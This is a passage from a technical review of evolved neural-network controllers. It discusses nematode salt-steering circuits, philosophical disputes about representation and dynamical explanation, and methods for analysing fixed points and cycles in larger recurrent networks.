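| Excites | Excites | Excites | Rises |
| Excites | Inhibits | Inhibits | Falls |
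| Inhibits | Excites | Inhibits | Falls |
| Inhibits | Inhibits | Excites | Rises |

The left side of the 2013 circuit corresponds to the third row. Only the last row fits both the finding of Li and colleagues and the AIZ recordings. If AIY carries the main signal from ASER to AIZ, the experiments imply that ASER inhibits AIY. This inference doesn't require an evolutionary search.

The table also shows that the constraint did not guarantee the correct AIZ activity. AIY inhibits AIZ in both the second and fourth rows, yet AIZ responds in opposite directions. The best unconstrained circuit happened to have inhibitory connections from AIY to AIZ, so it satisfied the constraint, but its AIZ activity was still wrong because ASER excited AIY. Hironaka and Sumi attribute the small difference between the two scores to which individual circuits happened to score best. The constrained circuit could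 have matched the recordings through the same kind of luck.

Modelling more neurons would also not determine which connections are excitatory and which are inhibitory. In *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics*, Kim, Florman and colleagues (2025) modelled 279 neurons together with the worm's muscles and body. Their basic model was not evolved. By default, it treats all acetylcholine synapses as excitatory, so it would treat the inhibitory connection from AIY to AIZ as excitatory. Users can change this setting.

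### The part of the mechanism that the recordings support

The evidence for the motor part of the mechanism is much stronger. *Follow the salt* (University of Tokyo, 2024) describes how Matsumoto's team held worms in a small device that left their heads free to swing, then changed the salt concentration. Falling salt activated the dorsal neck motor neuron, SMBD, only in the phase of its activity when the neck was bending towards the ventral side. Activating SMBD artificially during this phase made the next ventral bend shallower. In a gradient, this would turn the worm away from the side with less salt.

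The models had predicted this kind of response. In the circuit that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, SMBD was sensitive to salt during ventral sweeps, and falling salt increased its output. According to Matsumoto, it is still unknown how the neuron combines the two signals. The models produce the effect through saturation, but the worm could use another mechanism.

An experiment on mutant worms supports the idea that the animal compares concentrations between head sweeps. *Roles of the ClC chloride channel CLH-1 in food-associated salt chemotaxis behavior* (2021) describes worms in which ASER, the main salt sensor, responds poorly to repeated changes in salt. These worms lost klinotaxis whatever salt concentration they had grown up in. This would be expected if ASER had to follow the changes produced by each sweep, although damage to ASER might impair steering for other reasons.

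The 2013 circuit shows that an evolved model can be well understood without being the animal's mechanism. Izquierdo and Beer could trace its behaviour through each neuron, and changing its parameters had effects that fitted their account, but neither result depended on whether a worm uses the same signals. The ensemble of successful circuits gave a better indication of which features to trust. The motor neurons responded in the same way in all of these circuits, which the task largely determines, and the recordings support this response. The task does not determine the signs of the interneurons' responses, so an accurate analysis of one circuit could not show which signs the worm has.

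### A hypothesis about salt memory

Hironaka and Sumi also used their constrained circuit to explain a change in the worm's salt preference. Well-fed worms that grew up in saltier conditions than their current surroundings steer towards higher salt, while those from less salty conditions steer towards lower salt. Earlier experiments on klinokinesis had traced a similar reversal to ASER's resting release of the transmitter glutamate, which is higher in worms from saltier conditions. Hironaka and Sumi propose that this difference also reverses the sign of the connection from ASER to AIY.

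AIY has two relevant glutamate receptors. One, GLC-3, inhibits the cell and reaches half of its maximum activation at a glutamate concentration of 1.9 mM. The other, MGL-1, excites it. Nobody has reported the corresponding concentration for MGL-1, but for a related receptor it is only 0.009 mM. If MGL-1 is equally sensitive, and each receptor's activation follows the simplest binding curve, $c/(c+c_{1/2})$, doubling the glutamate concentration has very different effects at high and low levels:

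| Change in glutamate | Increase in GLC-3 activation | Increase in MGL-1 activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 mM | 17 percentage points | 0.4 points |
| 0.01 to 0.02 mM | 0.5 points | 16 points |

Extra glutamate mainly excites AIY when resting glutamate levels are low, but mainly inhibits it when they are high, because the excitatory receptor is already saturated. The signal from ASER could therefore change sign without any change in the wiring.

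Hironaka and Sumi gradually changed the ASER-to-AIY connections from inhibitory to excitatory, without modelling the receptors or changing the rest of the circuit. The simulated worm's preference reversed, as in the experiments. But most simulated worms turned away from the salt peak, while a few curved slightly towards it and then passed it.

The simple steering model explains why the reversal is incomplete. Let $k_L$ be the strength of the response to rising salt, through ASEL, and $k_R$ the strength of the response to falling salt, through ASER. When salt rises and falls by equal amounts in alternation, the overall strength is the average, $(k_L+k_R)/2$. Reversing ASER's effect changes this to $(k_L-k_R)/2$, which is negative only if ASER has the stronger effect. A worm heading steeply uphill may encounter no falling salt, in which case only ASEL is active and the worm still steers towards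 the peak. The model also suggests that stronger responses to falling salt would produce sharper turns downhill, as Izquierdo and Beer found in their circuits.

### Predictions that remain open

The proposed reversal between ASER and AIY is still a hypothesis, and Hironaka and Sumi agreed in the published reviews of their paper that experiments should verify it. Recording AIY's response to ASER in worms that grew up at different salt concentrations would test it directly. The sign of the connection from AIZ to SMB is also uncertain, and Hironaka and Sumi had too little data on it to constrain their searches.

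A more basic uncertainty is how much klinotaxis depends on AIY. A reviewer pointed out that, in experiments by Luo and colleagues (2014), killing AIY or AIZ had almost no effect on the chemotaxis index. Hironaka and Sumi replied that the index combines klinotaxis with klinokinesis, so one strategy may hide the loss of the other. This is plausible, but their circuit cannot be used to test it because it has neither klinokinesis nor alternative routes through other interneurons. AIY also does more in the animal than in the model. *Corollary discharge promotes a sustained motor state in a neural circuit* (2021) reports recordings at constant temperature in which AIY became more active when a worm began to move forwards and less active when it reversed. The ten-neuron circuit has no connection that could carry this signal to AIY.

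Killing one AIZ cell at a time would help decide between the models. Izquierdo and Beer's circuits need both AIZ cells, whereas the models of Chen and colleagues need AIZL but can do without AIZR. The experiment would have to measure gradual steering separately from sharp turns, or klinokinesis could again hide the result.

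## Disputes over what a dynamical analysis explains

Izquierdo and Beer could trace their nematode circuit's behaviour through every neuron, yet the living worm's neurons use different signals from the model's. Researchers were already disputing what such an analysis explains, and about which systems, in 2003, when the journal *Adaptive Behavior* published Beer's study of the circle and diamond agent with several commentaries. The commentators disagreed less about the mathematics than about what followed from Beer's failure to find a circle detector, a diamond detector or any other inner representation.

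### Knowledge and representation

Clark imagines a child playing the circle and diamond task as a video game. The child moves towards a diamond and at once knows this is a mistake, but cannot stop in time. Adults do much the same when they read a "do not flush" sign, understand it, and flush anyway. Beer's agent cannot make this kind of mistake because it judges and steers with the same neurons. Clark worries that if an analyst treats neurons, body and surroundings as interchangeable variables, the analysis will miss the difference between factors that change an action directly and those that change it by changing what the agent believes. He thinks things outside the brain can also belong to the second group, since people can keep track of a number on their fingers or on paper.

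This limit comes more from the agent than from the mathematics. The simulated arm that Tuci and colleagues evolved had two outputs that reported an object's category without moving the arm, so its report could be right while its hand moved as if it were touching the other object. An analyst could look for such trials and compare the trajectories of the reporting neurons with those of the motor neurons. But the analyst would call the reporting neurons' state a judgement because of the job the experimenter gave those neurons, not because of anything in the equations.

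Another dispute is over whether the method could have found a representation at all. In *Making Room for Representation*, Bullock (2003) distinguishes two ways a dynamical approach can be neutral about representations. It may be able to reveal them where they exist, or it may be unable to detect them. If it is unable to detect them, it would give a representation-free account even of a traditional symbol-processing program, and its failure to find representations in Beer's agent would not be evidence that the agent had none. Beer had looked for internal states that correspond fairly straightforwardly to objects and relations as we conceive of them. Bullock objects that the correspondence might be far from straightforward, or might involve features that matter to the agent but are missing from our description of its world.

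Later analyses show that the method can find something like a stored record. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer clamped and tracked their learning circuit with ordinary dynamical tools and found clusters of states that kept track of which smell went with which food. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) instead proposes a measure that does not require the analyst to guess in advance what a neuron stands for. It counts the information that the internal states $M$ share with the environment $E$ beyond what the current sensor readings $S$ already provide:

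$$R=I(E;M\mid S).$$

Suppose a pulse of input switches on the self-exciting neuron with weight 6 and bias $-3$ in half of all trials. After the pulse, the sensor reads zero in every trial, but the neuron is on only if the pulse came, so $R$ is one bit. A neuron that only copies its sensor has an $R$ of zero, however well it correlates with the world. $R$ increased as two kinds of network evolved on a version of Beer's task. A high $R$ does not show that the agent uses the information, because a neuron with no outgoing connections could also have one. A test like Fitzpatrick's kicks is therefore still necessary.

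In *Mind/body problems?*, the philosopher Manuel de Pinedo and the computer scientist Jason Noble urge Beer to go further. They think Beer assumed that words like "knowledge" and "meaning" must either reduce to inner representations or drop out of the science. They reject this choice because it presupposes that thought happens inside the head. On their view, knowledge belongs to the agent and its surroundings together, just as perception and action do in Beer's analysis. They also point out that Beer has to describe the agent as a circle catcher and diamond avoider. Someone who had only the sixteen equations might never work out that the complex dynamics served to catch circles.

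A dynamical analysis needs a description of what the agent does, but that description can be wrong. For example, "circle catcher" would have been the obvious name for Fitzpatrick's agent, but it responded to width. The fitness score measures what evolution selected for, and the analyst needs experiments to establish what the agent distinguishes.

Shimon Edelman stated his objection in the title of his commentary, *But Will It Scale Up? Not without Representations*. The circle and diamond task gives little evidence against his claim, since Mirolli found that agents with no internal states could perform well on it. A harder test needed a task in which the agent had to remember something. Beer answered the commentators in *Arches and Stones in Cognitive Architecture*. The title recalls Italo Calvino's *Invisible Cities*, in which Marco Polo says that a bridge rests on its arch and not on any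 one stone, but that without stones there is no arch. The image suits Beer's analysis, which traced the agent's choice to the coupled system and then examined the individual neurons.

### One agent, two analyses

Paul Williams and Beer evolved agents for a task called relational categorization. An object called the cue falls first, followed by a second object called the probe. The agent has to catch or avoid the probe depending on whether it is larger or smaller than the cue, so the same probe can require opposite responses in different trials. The agent observes the cue but cannot move during this stage, so it cannot store the cue's size in its position, as a reactive agent might.

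Williams and Beer began applying information theory to these agents in 2010, and in 2015 they analysed one agent with both information theory and dynamical systems theory. Their main informational measure was mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

With eight equally likely cue sizes, for example, a neuron that reveals the exact size carries three bits, and one that only separates the four smallest from the four largest carries one bit. By calculating this for each neuron at each moment, Williams and Beer traced how information about the cue entered the network, which neurons held it after the cue was gone, and how the network then combined it with information about the probe to produce information about relative size.

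The dynamical analysis showed how the network turned that stored difference into a choice. For successive moments of the probe's fall, Beer and Williams held the sensor input fixed and found the network's attractors. At first there was only one attractor, and the trajectories for all trials headed towards it. A bifurcation later produced two, and the trajectories split into one bundle that led to catching and another to avoidance.

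A single neuron can illustrate how a network might compare a remembered size with a present one. Take the self-exciting neuron again and express the two sizes as inputs $c$ and $p$ between $-0.4$ and 0.4. Suppose the cue leaves the neuron at the unstable equilibrium for input $c$, where the leak, the self-excitation and $c$ would exactly cancel. When the probe supplies $p$ instead, the state starts to move according to

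$$\tau\frac{dy}{dt}=p-c.$$

The cue sets the neuron's state and the probe sets the boundary between the two basins, so the neuron switches on if the probe is larger than the cue and off if it is smaller. The neuron could not hold the cue's size for long, because with no input between the objects, its state's distance from the balance point at 3 would grow by about 65% per time constant. A network with a longer delay would need to store the size somewhere more stable.

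The information-theoretic and dynamical analyses can be related through bundles of trajectories. In the agent that Beer and Williams studied, one neuron carried the most information about relative size when the catching and avoiding trajectories were furthest apart. This is expected, because mutual information measures how well a neuron's state separates one group of trials from another. It is a property of many trials rather than of the single trial that a trajectory describes. Information theory can therefore locate a distinction in the network, but explaining why the distinction grows or fades requires an analysis of the dynamics.

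The information figures also depend on how finely the analyst distinguishes the neurons' outputs. If the pulse to the self-exciting neuron lasts only ten time constants, the neuron falls back towards its lower state and seems to lose the information about the pulse. In a noiseless simulation, though, its state never exactly matches that of a neuron that received no pulse. The bit of information disappears only because the analyst groups nearby outputs together, or because noise makes them indistinguishable.

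*Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks* describes a later set of 100 networks, evolved in separate runs for relational categorization. In the best network, information about the cue came at first only from the environment, then from both the environment and the network, and during the delay only from the network. This network classified every probe correctly but scored 93.12% because small deviations in its output lowered its score.

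Edelman could point to the stored cue size as a representation, and Beer could reply that evolution and ordinary dynamics produced it without anyone building in symbols. Beer's talk abstract, *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, describes information theory and dynamical systems theory as lenses for examining the same system and argues against asking which is right. *Counting with Cilia*, an essay on cognition in very simple organisms, likewise presents the 2015 study as evidence that the two mathematical languages are complementary. This settles the dispute about mathematics better than the one about minds, because one can calculate mutual information even for a thermostat, so an informational description of a system cannot show that it thinks.

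### Does an explanation have to describe a mechanism?

Philosophers have asked a more general question, whether a dynamical model explains a behaviour or only describes it. Their usual example is not an evolved agent but the Haken–Kelso–Bunz model of two index fingers moving back and forth. If $\phi$ is the difference in phase between the fingers, then

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt}=-a\sin\phi-2b\sin2\phi,$$

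where $b/a$ falls as the fingers move faster. Moving in phase ($\phi=0$) is always stable. Near the opposite pattern ($\phi=180^\circ$), small deviations change at the rate $a-4b$, so that pattern is stable only if $b/a$ is above 1/4. The model correctly predicts that people who speed up will switch from the antiphase pattern to the in-phase one, and that they will not switch back when they slow down.

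The finger equation has no terms for muscles or neurons. David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that a model of this kind explains a phenomenon only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts, activities or properties of the mechanism responsible, and its mathematical dependencies correspond to causal relations among them. In their view, a model that fails this requirement may predict well but does not explain. Craver had granted in earlier work that a descriptive law can answer some questions about what would happen if conditions changed, though the law does not show why it holds or when it would break down. The finger equation, for instance, applies to any pair of suitably coupled oscillators but gives no way to tell whether a given pair qualifies.

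Anthony Chemero and Michael Silberstein had taken a more permissive position in 2008. As pluralists, they think different phenomena may call for different kinds of explanation, and they saw dynamical models as a real alternative to mechanistic ones. Defenders of this view point out that dynamical models do more than summarize data, because they also apply to situations nobody has observed. They also see an advantage in equations that can include parameters both inside and outside the body.

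Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, argues that both sides had relied too heavily on the finger model. He reads Beer's analysis of the circle and diamond agent as a mechanistic explanation in dynamical terms. On this reading, the mechanism's parts are the embodied network and the environment, and Beer's steady-state velocity maps and trajectories describe how they affect each other. The agent reverses if it stays long enough in a region that favours the opposite direction, and otherwise overshoots. Its side-to-side scanning is a sequence of these reversals and overshoots.

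This account also has levels, as mechanistic explanations in biology do. Beer made a separate velocity map for each of four interneurons, and the sum of these maps closely resembled the map for the whole agent. He left out the fifth interneuron, the middle one, because it seemed to play no significant part. The interneuron in the same position cancels out of the steering equation in Fitzpatrick's mirror-symmetric network.

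Zednik's reading meets a criterion that Craver himself proposed, which is that a description of a mechanism should be usable for manipulation and control. Shrinking the central region of the map makes the agent avoid objects more often, and enlarging it at the expense of the surrounding regions makes it catch more. Zednik adds that a faster agent should overshoot more. This also happens in the simple lag model, where an agent with $k\tau=0.2$ approaches smoothly but one that moves more than 25% faster for the same motor output overshoots.

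Some philosophers had thought this kind of explanation impossible when two parts continuously affect each other, because neither part would make a separate contribution. Zednik replies that one can describe what a part would do if its input were held constant. That works for Beer's agent, but for the perceptual crosser that Merritt and colleagues analysed, the description would include a rhythm that the agent never uses. Descriptions of this kind therefore need to be checked against the trajectories of the coupled system, as Beer did by drawing those trajectories over the maps.

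Zednik's mechanism also extends beyond the agent. The philosopher William Bechtel, by contrast, holds that the mechanism for a mental phenomenon lies within the mind or brain and that the environment supplies background conditions. Craver's rule is that a mechanism includes whatever is relevant to the phenomenon being explained. For the walkers, this puts the boundary in different places depending on the question. The leg is part of the mechanism that produces a reflexive walker's rhythm, but not of the one that produces a central generator's. But if the question is how far the insect walks, the leg is part of the mechanism in both.

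The full equations for a simulated agent easily meet Kaplan and Craver's requirement, since each variable is a part of the agent or its world. The requirement is harder to meet when the same equations are supposed to model an animal. Each variable in the 2013 nematode circuit corresponds to a named neuron, but some of the dependencies have the wrong sign. By this standard, the circuit explains how the simulated worm steers but only part of how the real one does.

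The pluralists' best cases among evolved networks are general results, such as the rule that two neurons that excite each other cannot oscillate under constant input. An analyst who knows this rule would learn nothing more by tracing the activity of one failed circuit after another. The rule still concerns connections between neurons, so a mechanist could accept it as a fact about how such parts can be organized. A purely descriptive law is more limited. For example, the lag model with $k$ and $\tau$ fitted to an agent's recorded movements might predict the scanning from new starting positions, but it could not predict the effect of changing one of the network's weights.

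Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, argue that Beer's agents can provide genuine dynamical explanations without being labelled mechanistic. They also argue that the agents expose misconceptions about which behaviours require internal representations.

### Real and invented animals

Barbara Webb, who builds robots to test hypotheses about how crickets find a singing mate, objects in *Animals versus Animats: Or Why Not Model the Real Iguana?* (2009) that even a complete explanation of an invented agent might tell biologists nothing. An animat is an artificial animal, and the iguana refers to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1978 suggestion that researchers invent a whole simple creature, such as a Martian iguana, instead of modelling a fragment of human thought. Webb holds that Beer's agents, however abstract, are supposed to represent mechanisms that matter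 in biology. Their relevance therefore depends on how closely they correspond to real cognitive systems, and the modeller has to spell out that correspondence.

Beer and Williams replied in *Animals and Animats: Why Not Both Iguanas?*, whose title makes the case for pursuing both kinds of work. A longer defence comes from Barandiaran and Chemero, in *Animats in the Modeling Ecosystem*, who think Webb judges every model by a standard that suits only one kind:

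| Kind of model | What it should match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Measurable quantities in the target, almost one for one | Webb's robot cricket |
| Functional | The target's behaviour, but not each variable | Many models in cognitive psychology |
| Generic | Principles common to many complex systems | Random Boolean networks |
| Conceptual | The ideas and assumptions of a theory | Beer's circle and diamond agent |

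A conceptual model is a thought experiment too complicated to carry out without a computer. Barandiaran and Chemero's example is the Baldwin effect, in which learning during animals' lives alters the course of their evolution. In 1987, Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it in a simulation that represented no particular species, and biologists took up the subject again. Modeling a particular species would not have helped, because the claim was about evolution in general. Barandiaran and Chemero argue that Beer's agent similarly challenged the view that certain tasks require internal representations, and that details of a real animal could have obscured the point.

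This reply is logically sound, because a single counterexample, even an invented one, refutes a claim that something is necessary. The choice of example is weaker, because Mirolli's reactive agents suggest that the task never required representations. Relational categorization does require memory, and Beer and Williams found that the network performing it stored information about the cue.

Counterexamples also cannot show what animals do. Barandiaran and Chemero's classification allows for this, since a model's kind depends on how its makers interpret it. Beer's agent needs no counterpart in nature if it illustrates what is possible, but Webb's demand applies in full if someone uses the agent to claim that animals categorize objects in this way. Webb reports that later experiments supported some of the hypotheses from the cricket robot and contradicted others. Recordings from living worms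 have likewise supported some hypotheses from the evolved nematode circuits and contradicted others.

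## What happens to the analysis as networks grow

Edelman doubted that agents without representations would scale up to harder tasks. The methods for analysing agents also have a scaling problem, and the most complete analyses cover networks with no more than 14 neurons. Some parts of this problem are severe only in the worst case, and evolved networks can be much easier to study than that.

### Worst cases and typical cases

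The parameter counts in this table are for fully connected CTRNNs. The equilibrium counts are for networks of bistable neurons with no connections between them, so each neuron independently has three equilibria, two of them stable.

| Neurons | Parameters | Equilibria | Stable equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 5 | 35 | 243 | 32 |
| 14 | 224 | 4,782,969 | 16,384 |
| 100 | 10,200 | about $5\times10^{47}$ | about $10^{30}$ |

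The number of parameters, $N^2+2N$, matters most when charting every possible network. Testing every combination of ten values per parameter would take $10^8$ networks with two neurons and $10^{35}$ with five. An analyst studying one evolved network already has its parameters, so this growth is much less of an obstacle. The network may also have fewer parameters than the formula gives, as Fitzpatrick's mirror-symmetric, 14-neuron circle-catcher did.

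The equilibrium counts are a worst case. If we replace each sigmoid with three line segments, each combination of segments gives a linear system with at most one isolated solution, so the network has at most $3^N$ isolated equilibria. Connections between neurons can make the number far smaller. Connecting the two self-exciting neurons and resetting their biases reduced the number of equilibria from nine to one. The agent that Candadai and Izquierdo evolved for two tasks had a single attractor at every input they tested.

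Analysts can simplify a network by treating saturated neurons as constants, but Beer and Daniels found that the parameters of a large random network rarely guarantee saturation. Their method for calculating the probability of saturation scales well. Calculating the probability that exactly $M$ of $N$ neurons are active (unsaturated) takes $(N-M+1)(N-M+2)$ one-dimensional integrals, or 10,302 for the probability that all the neurons in a 100-neuron network are saturated. But this probability describes random networks as a group. An analyst still has to run a particular agent to find out which of its neurons stay saturated as it behaves.

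A plot has at most three axes, so it cannot give each neuron its own axis once a network has four or more neurons. For a 14-neuron network, there are 364 possible sets of three neurons to plot. How much each plot leaves out depends on how many directions the network's activity varies in, which may be far fewer than 14.

Behaviour typically depends on transients in networks of every size. The monostable light-seekers, the perceptual crosser and the associative learner can all work without settling at an attractor. A larger agent may also have more sensors, which increases the number of clamped portraits. Ten readings on each of seven sensors make ten million combinations. The agent's surroundings can reduce this number. For example, a circle-catcher's readings for a given shape depend only on the object's height and offset, so ten values of each give 100 combinations. The analyst still has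 to follow the trajectories through these portraits.

### Bifurcation charts beyond three neurons

*Input Space Bifurcation Manifolds of RNNs* (Haschke and Steil, 2004) derives exact expressions for the bifurcation manifolds of networks that update in discrete time steps. It keeps the weights fixed and treats constant inputs as the parameters. Like Beer's calculation for CTRNNs, the derivation first solves for the slopes of the sigmoids and then converts these slopes into inputs.

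Each slope below the maximum corresponds to two outputs, so for $n$ neurons the conversion can turn one manifold in the space of slopes into $2^n$ manifolds in the space of inputs. That is eight for three neurons and 16,384 for 14. Haschke and Steil concluded that computing and displaying the manifolds was not feasible for more than three neurons.

Faster computers make the manifolds easier to compute but not to display, because those of a four-neuron network are three-dimensional and lie in a four-dimensional space. Beer's examples stop at almost the same size, even though he simplified the expressions by setting every time constant to 1. For four neurons, he found the formula for the Hopf manifold too complicated to print and showed the Hopf–Hopf bifurcations only as a three-dimensional projection. Neither set of formulas covers the bifurcations of limit cycles, which a complete chart would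 also need.

If an agent has few sensors, an analyst can study just the cross-section of the input space in which those sensor inputs vary. Haschke and Steil point out that this cross-section can still be complicated, because the bifurcation conditions involve every neuron. But it can often be computed. Merritt and colleagues followed the equilibria of a three-neuron circuit as one sensor reading changed, and the same procedure works in a larger network if it has few equilibria.

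Some wiring also makes the problem smaller. If connections run from one group of neurons to another but not back, the matrix for small displacements has the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} A & 0 \\ B & C \end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvalues are those of $A$ together with those of $C$. The two groups therefore have separate bifurcation conditions. Haschke and Steil used this property in a three-neuron network in which a two-neuron oscillator drives a bistable neuron. The oscillator sets the frequency, and a constant input to the bistable neuron sets how strongly that neuron oscillates.

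Fitzpatrick's circle-catcher has one-way wiring of this kind. At fixed sensor readings, each sensory neuron has one equilibrium, and the interneurons' equilibrium determines that of the motor neurons. Only the five interneurons connect to one another, so with piecewise-linear sigmoids the network can have at most $3^5=243$ isolated equilibria, rather than the $3^{14}=4{,}782{,}969$ that counting all 14 neurons would give.

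### Searching for fixed and slow points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, did not attempt a complete portrait. They looked only for places where a network's state moves slowly or not at all. If the state $x$ moves with velocity $F(x)$, they define

$$q(x)=\tfrac12|F(x)|^2,$$

which is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. An optimization program changes $x$ to make $q$ as small as possible, starting from many states that the network visited during its task. The analyst then calculates the eigenvalues at each point the program finds. Simulation cannot replace this search. Running a network forwards leads to stable equilibria, and running it backwards leads to those that repel in every direction, but neither leads to saddles.

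The search also finds slow points, where $q$ is small but not zero. For example, at an input of 0.5 the self-exciting neuron with weight 6 and bias $-3$ no longer has a lower equilibrium, so a search for equilibria alone would find only the upper one. But $q$ still has a local minimum at $y\approx1.68$. The neuron takes so long to switch on because its state moves by only about 0.085 per time constant there.

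Sussillo and Barak tried the method on trained networks much larger than the analysed controllers. One had 1,000 units and stored three bits, a task Maheswaranathan and colleagues later gave to thousands of networks. From 600 starting points, the search found 26 equilibria. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use.

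To test whether the network used the saddles, they increased the strength of an input pulse in small steps. With each increase, the trajectory passed closer to a saddle, until at a certain strength it crossed to the next memory. The network had the eight stable states that its task required, although 1,000 neurons could have vastly more. How hard it was to understand therefore depended more on the task than on the number of neurons.

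A second network, with 200 units, produced a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, set by a constant input. For each input, Sussillo and Barak found an equilibrium in the middle of the oscillation with two unstable directions. The imaginary part of its eigenvalues closely matched the required frequency.

That match may not hold in other networks. For the two-neuron oscillator with self-weights of 6 and cross-weights of 2 and $-2$, the eigenvalues at the central equilibrium are $0.5\pm0.5i$, which gives a period of $2\pi/0.5\approx12.6$ time constants, but the circuit's actual period is about 22. Sussillo and Barak checked that their linear approximation was reasonable along the oscillations they studied, and anyone analyzing another rhythm would need to do the same.

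Sussillo and Barak's third network had 100 units and gave the average of the last two input pulses, so it had to remember two continuous values. A perfect memory would need a plane of equilibria. The trained network had only two equilibria, on an approximate plane of slow points where the state drifted very little during a trial. Sussillo and Barak approximated the network with a series of linear systems, each linearized around the nearest of 2,000 slow points, and ran both from the same states. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for storing a new pulse and 0.074 for moving the previous pulse to the older memory. These errors measure how much accuracy the simplification loses, which a plot of the plane would not show.

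The method may not find every equilibrium. Its starting points come from normal operation, so it can miss an attractor that the network would reach only after an unusual disturbance. A limit cycle may not appear as a minimum of $q$, because the state can move quickly all the way around it. Sussillo and Barak held the input constant or omitted it during the search, which is a serious limitation for an agent whose movements keep changing its sensor readings. They suggested extending the method to changing input. They also deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would help with harder ones.

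### Projections and low-rank networks

Researchers often plot the activity of a large network using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which recorded activity varies most. Plots usually show the first two or three of these directions, called components. The calculation is easy even for thousands of neurons, but a direction with little variation can still determine what the network does. In the three-bit network, the first three components separated the eight memories, but the input pulses moved the state in other directions. Sussillo and Barak needed another plot, with an input direction as one axis, to show how a pulse changed a memory.

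A low-rank network allows an exact reduction. In the simplest case, rank one, every weight is a product $w_{ij}=m_i n_j$. All the neurons then receive the same signal from the network, scaled by their own $m_i$. If they also have equal time constants and no external input, the state soon takes the form $y_i=m_i k$, because the leak removes everything else. A single equation describes what remains:

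$$\tau\frac{dk}{dt}=-k+\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j\,\sigma(m_j k+\theta_j).$$

For example, a network might have 100 neurons, with all 10,000 weights equal to 0.06 and every bias equal to $-3$. With $m_j=1$ and $n_j=0.06$, its equation becomes that of the single self-exciting neuron with weight 6, so the network has three equilibria and an analyst can draw its long-run behaviour on a line. A rank-two network needs two variables, a rank-three network needs three, and so on, however many neurons it has.

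Evolved CTRNNs usually have unequal time constants, so this reduction only partly applies. The equilibria of a rank-one network still follow from one equation, but the neurons approach them at different speeds, so describing the transients may require all $N$ variables. Mutation also changes weights separately, so the weight matrix does not stay low-rank unless the experimenter constrains it.

Ordinary training does not produce a strictly low-rank network either. Training the three-bit network amounted to adding a rank-three matrix to its random weights, which remained in place. Researchers can instead fit a low-rank network to the recorded activity of an unrestricted one, or search the trained weights for a small subspace that matters for the task. They can use the fitted network to predict the effects of silencing groups of neurons, then test those predictions in the original. Without such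 tests, a good fit shows only that the two networks match under the recorded conditions.

### Exact search in piecewise-linear networks

In 2023, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, introduced an exact search for networks whose units have a kink instead of a smooth curve. Their networks follow

$$z_t=Az_{t-1}+W\max(z_{t-1},0)+h,$$

where $A$ is diagonal and $h$ is a constant. Each of the $M$ units is either above or below zero, which divides the state space into $2^M$ regions. The network is linear within each region.

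To find a fixed point, the algorithm picks a random region and solves the linear equations that hold there. If the solution lies in that region, it is a fixed point of the network. If not, the algorithm tries the region where the solution landed. After too many failures, it starts again from another random region. To find a cycle of $k$ steps, it picks $k$ regions, one for each step.

The same procedure can find the equilibria of the self-exciting neuron if three straight lines replace its sigmoid. The output is then 0 for $x$ below $-2$, 1 for $x$ above 2, and $x/4+1/2$ in between. With a bias of $-3$ and no input, guessing "off" gives $x=-3$, which is consistent because it is below $-2$. Guessing the middle segment gives $x=0$ and guessing "on" gives $x=3$, which are also consistent.

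An input of 1.5 shows why the algorithm needs restarts. Guessing "off" now gives $x=-1.5$, which lies in the middle segment. The equation for that segment gives $x=-3$, which leads back to "off", so the search loops. It succeeds only if a restart guesses "on", which gives the true equilibrium at $x=4.5$.

The answers are exact for the piecewise-linear network but not for a sigmoid network it approximates. For example, at an input of 0.5, the piecewise-linear neuron still has a low equilibrium, at $x=-2.5$, which the sigmoid neuron has already lost.

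Eisenmann and colleagues applied the search to a network trained to reproduce the voltage of a rodent cortical neuron. The network had six state variables, 272 parameters and 20 hidden units, which gave it $2^{20}$ linear regions, about a million. Its spiking was a stable cycle of 39 steps. The algorithm found this cycle without trying every sequence of 39 regions, of which there are more than $10^{234}$.

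In tests on two-unit networks, the number of combinations the search tried grew roughly in proportion to cycle length. For larger networks, Eisenmann and colleagues planted one known fixed point and counted how many regions the algorithm tried before finding it. The growth of that number depended on the eigenvalues but was polynomial or slower in the cases they considered reasonable.

They also proved that the search takes at most linear time under certain conditions, which include $\|A\|+\|W\|<1$. This guarantee covers only easy networks, because the inequality means that each step brings any two states closer together, so the network has exactly one fixed point and no cycles. For networks with several attractors, the evidence for the algorithm's speed comes from the tests.

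The search cannot confirm that it has found everything. It does not find chaotic attractors or map basins of attraction, and it assumes constant input. But it can compare versions of a network whose parameters differ slightly. During training on the cortical neuron, one sudden rise in error came from a bifurcation after which the network's states diverged towards minus infinity. A similar comparison between a parent and its mutated offspring could show whether a jump in fitness came from a bifurcation.

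### Cycles in agents with hundreds of hidden variables

In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied large recurrent networks while they controlled agents. Each network served as a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and its hidden state had between 256 and 512 variables. Some were plain recurrent networks. Others used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which learn how much of their old state to keep, or Mamba, a newer design that also carries a state forward. A GRU layer with 256 units has 196,608 recurrent weights, compared with 10,000 in a 100-neuron CTRNN.

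Li and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated mazes and arcade-style games. Each maze was a 10-by-10 grid, and an agent saw only the nine squares around it. They trained some agents with a gradient method and others with evolution strategies, which make random changes to the parameters and favour the changes that score well. The score for the maze agents was the length of their final route, so those trained with evolution strategies count as evolved controllers.

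Each trial consisted of several episodes in the same maze or game level. When an agent reached the goal, it went back to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned. After a few episodes, it repeated the same route. Its hidden state then traced a closed loop, returning after each episode to within about $10^{-5}$ of where it started. Li and colleagues measured this distance in the full hidden space, so the loop did not close only in a projection.

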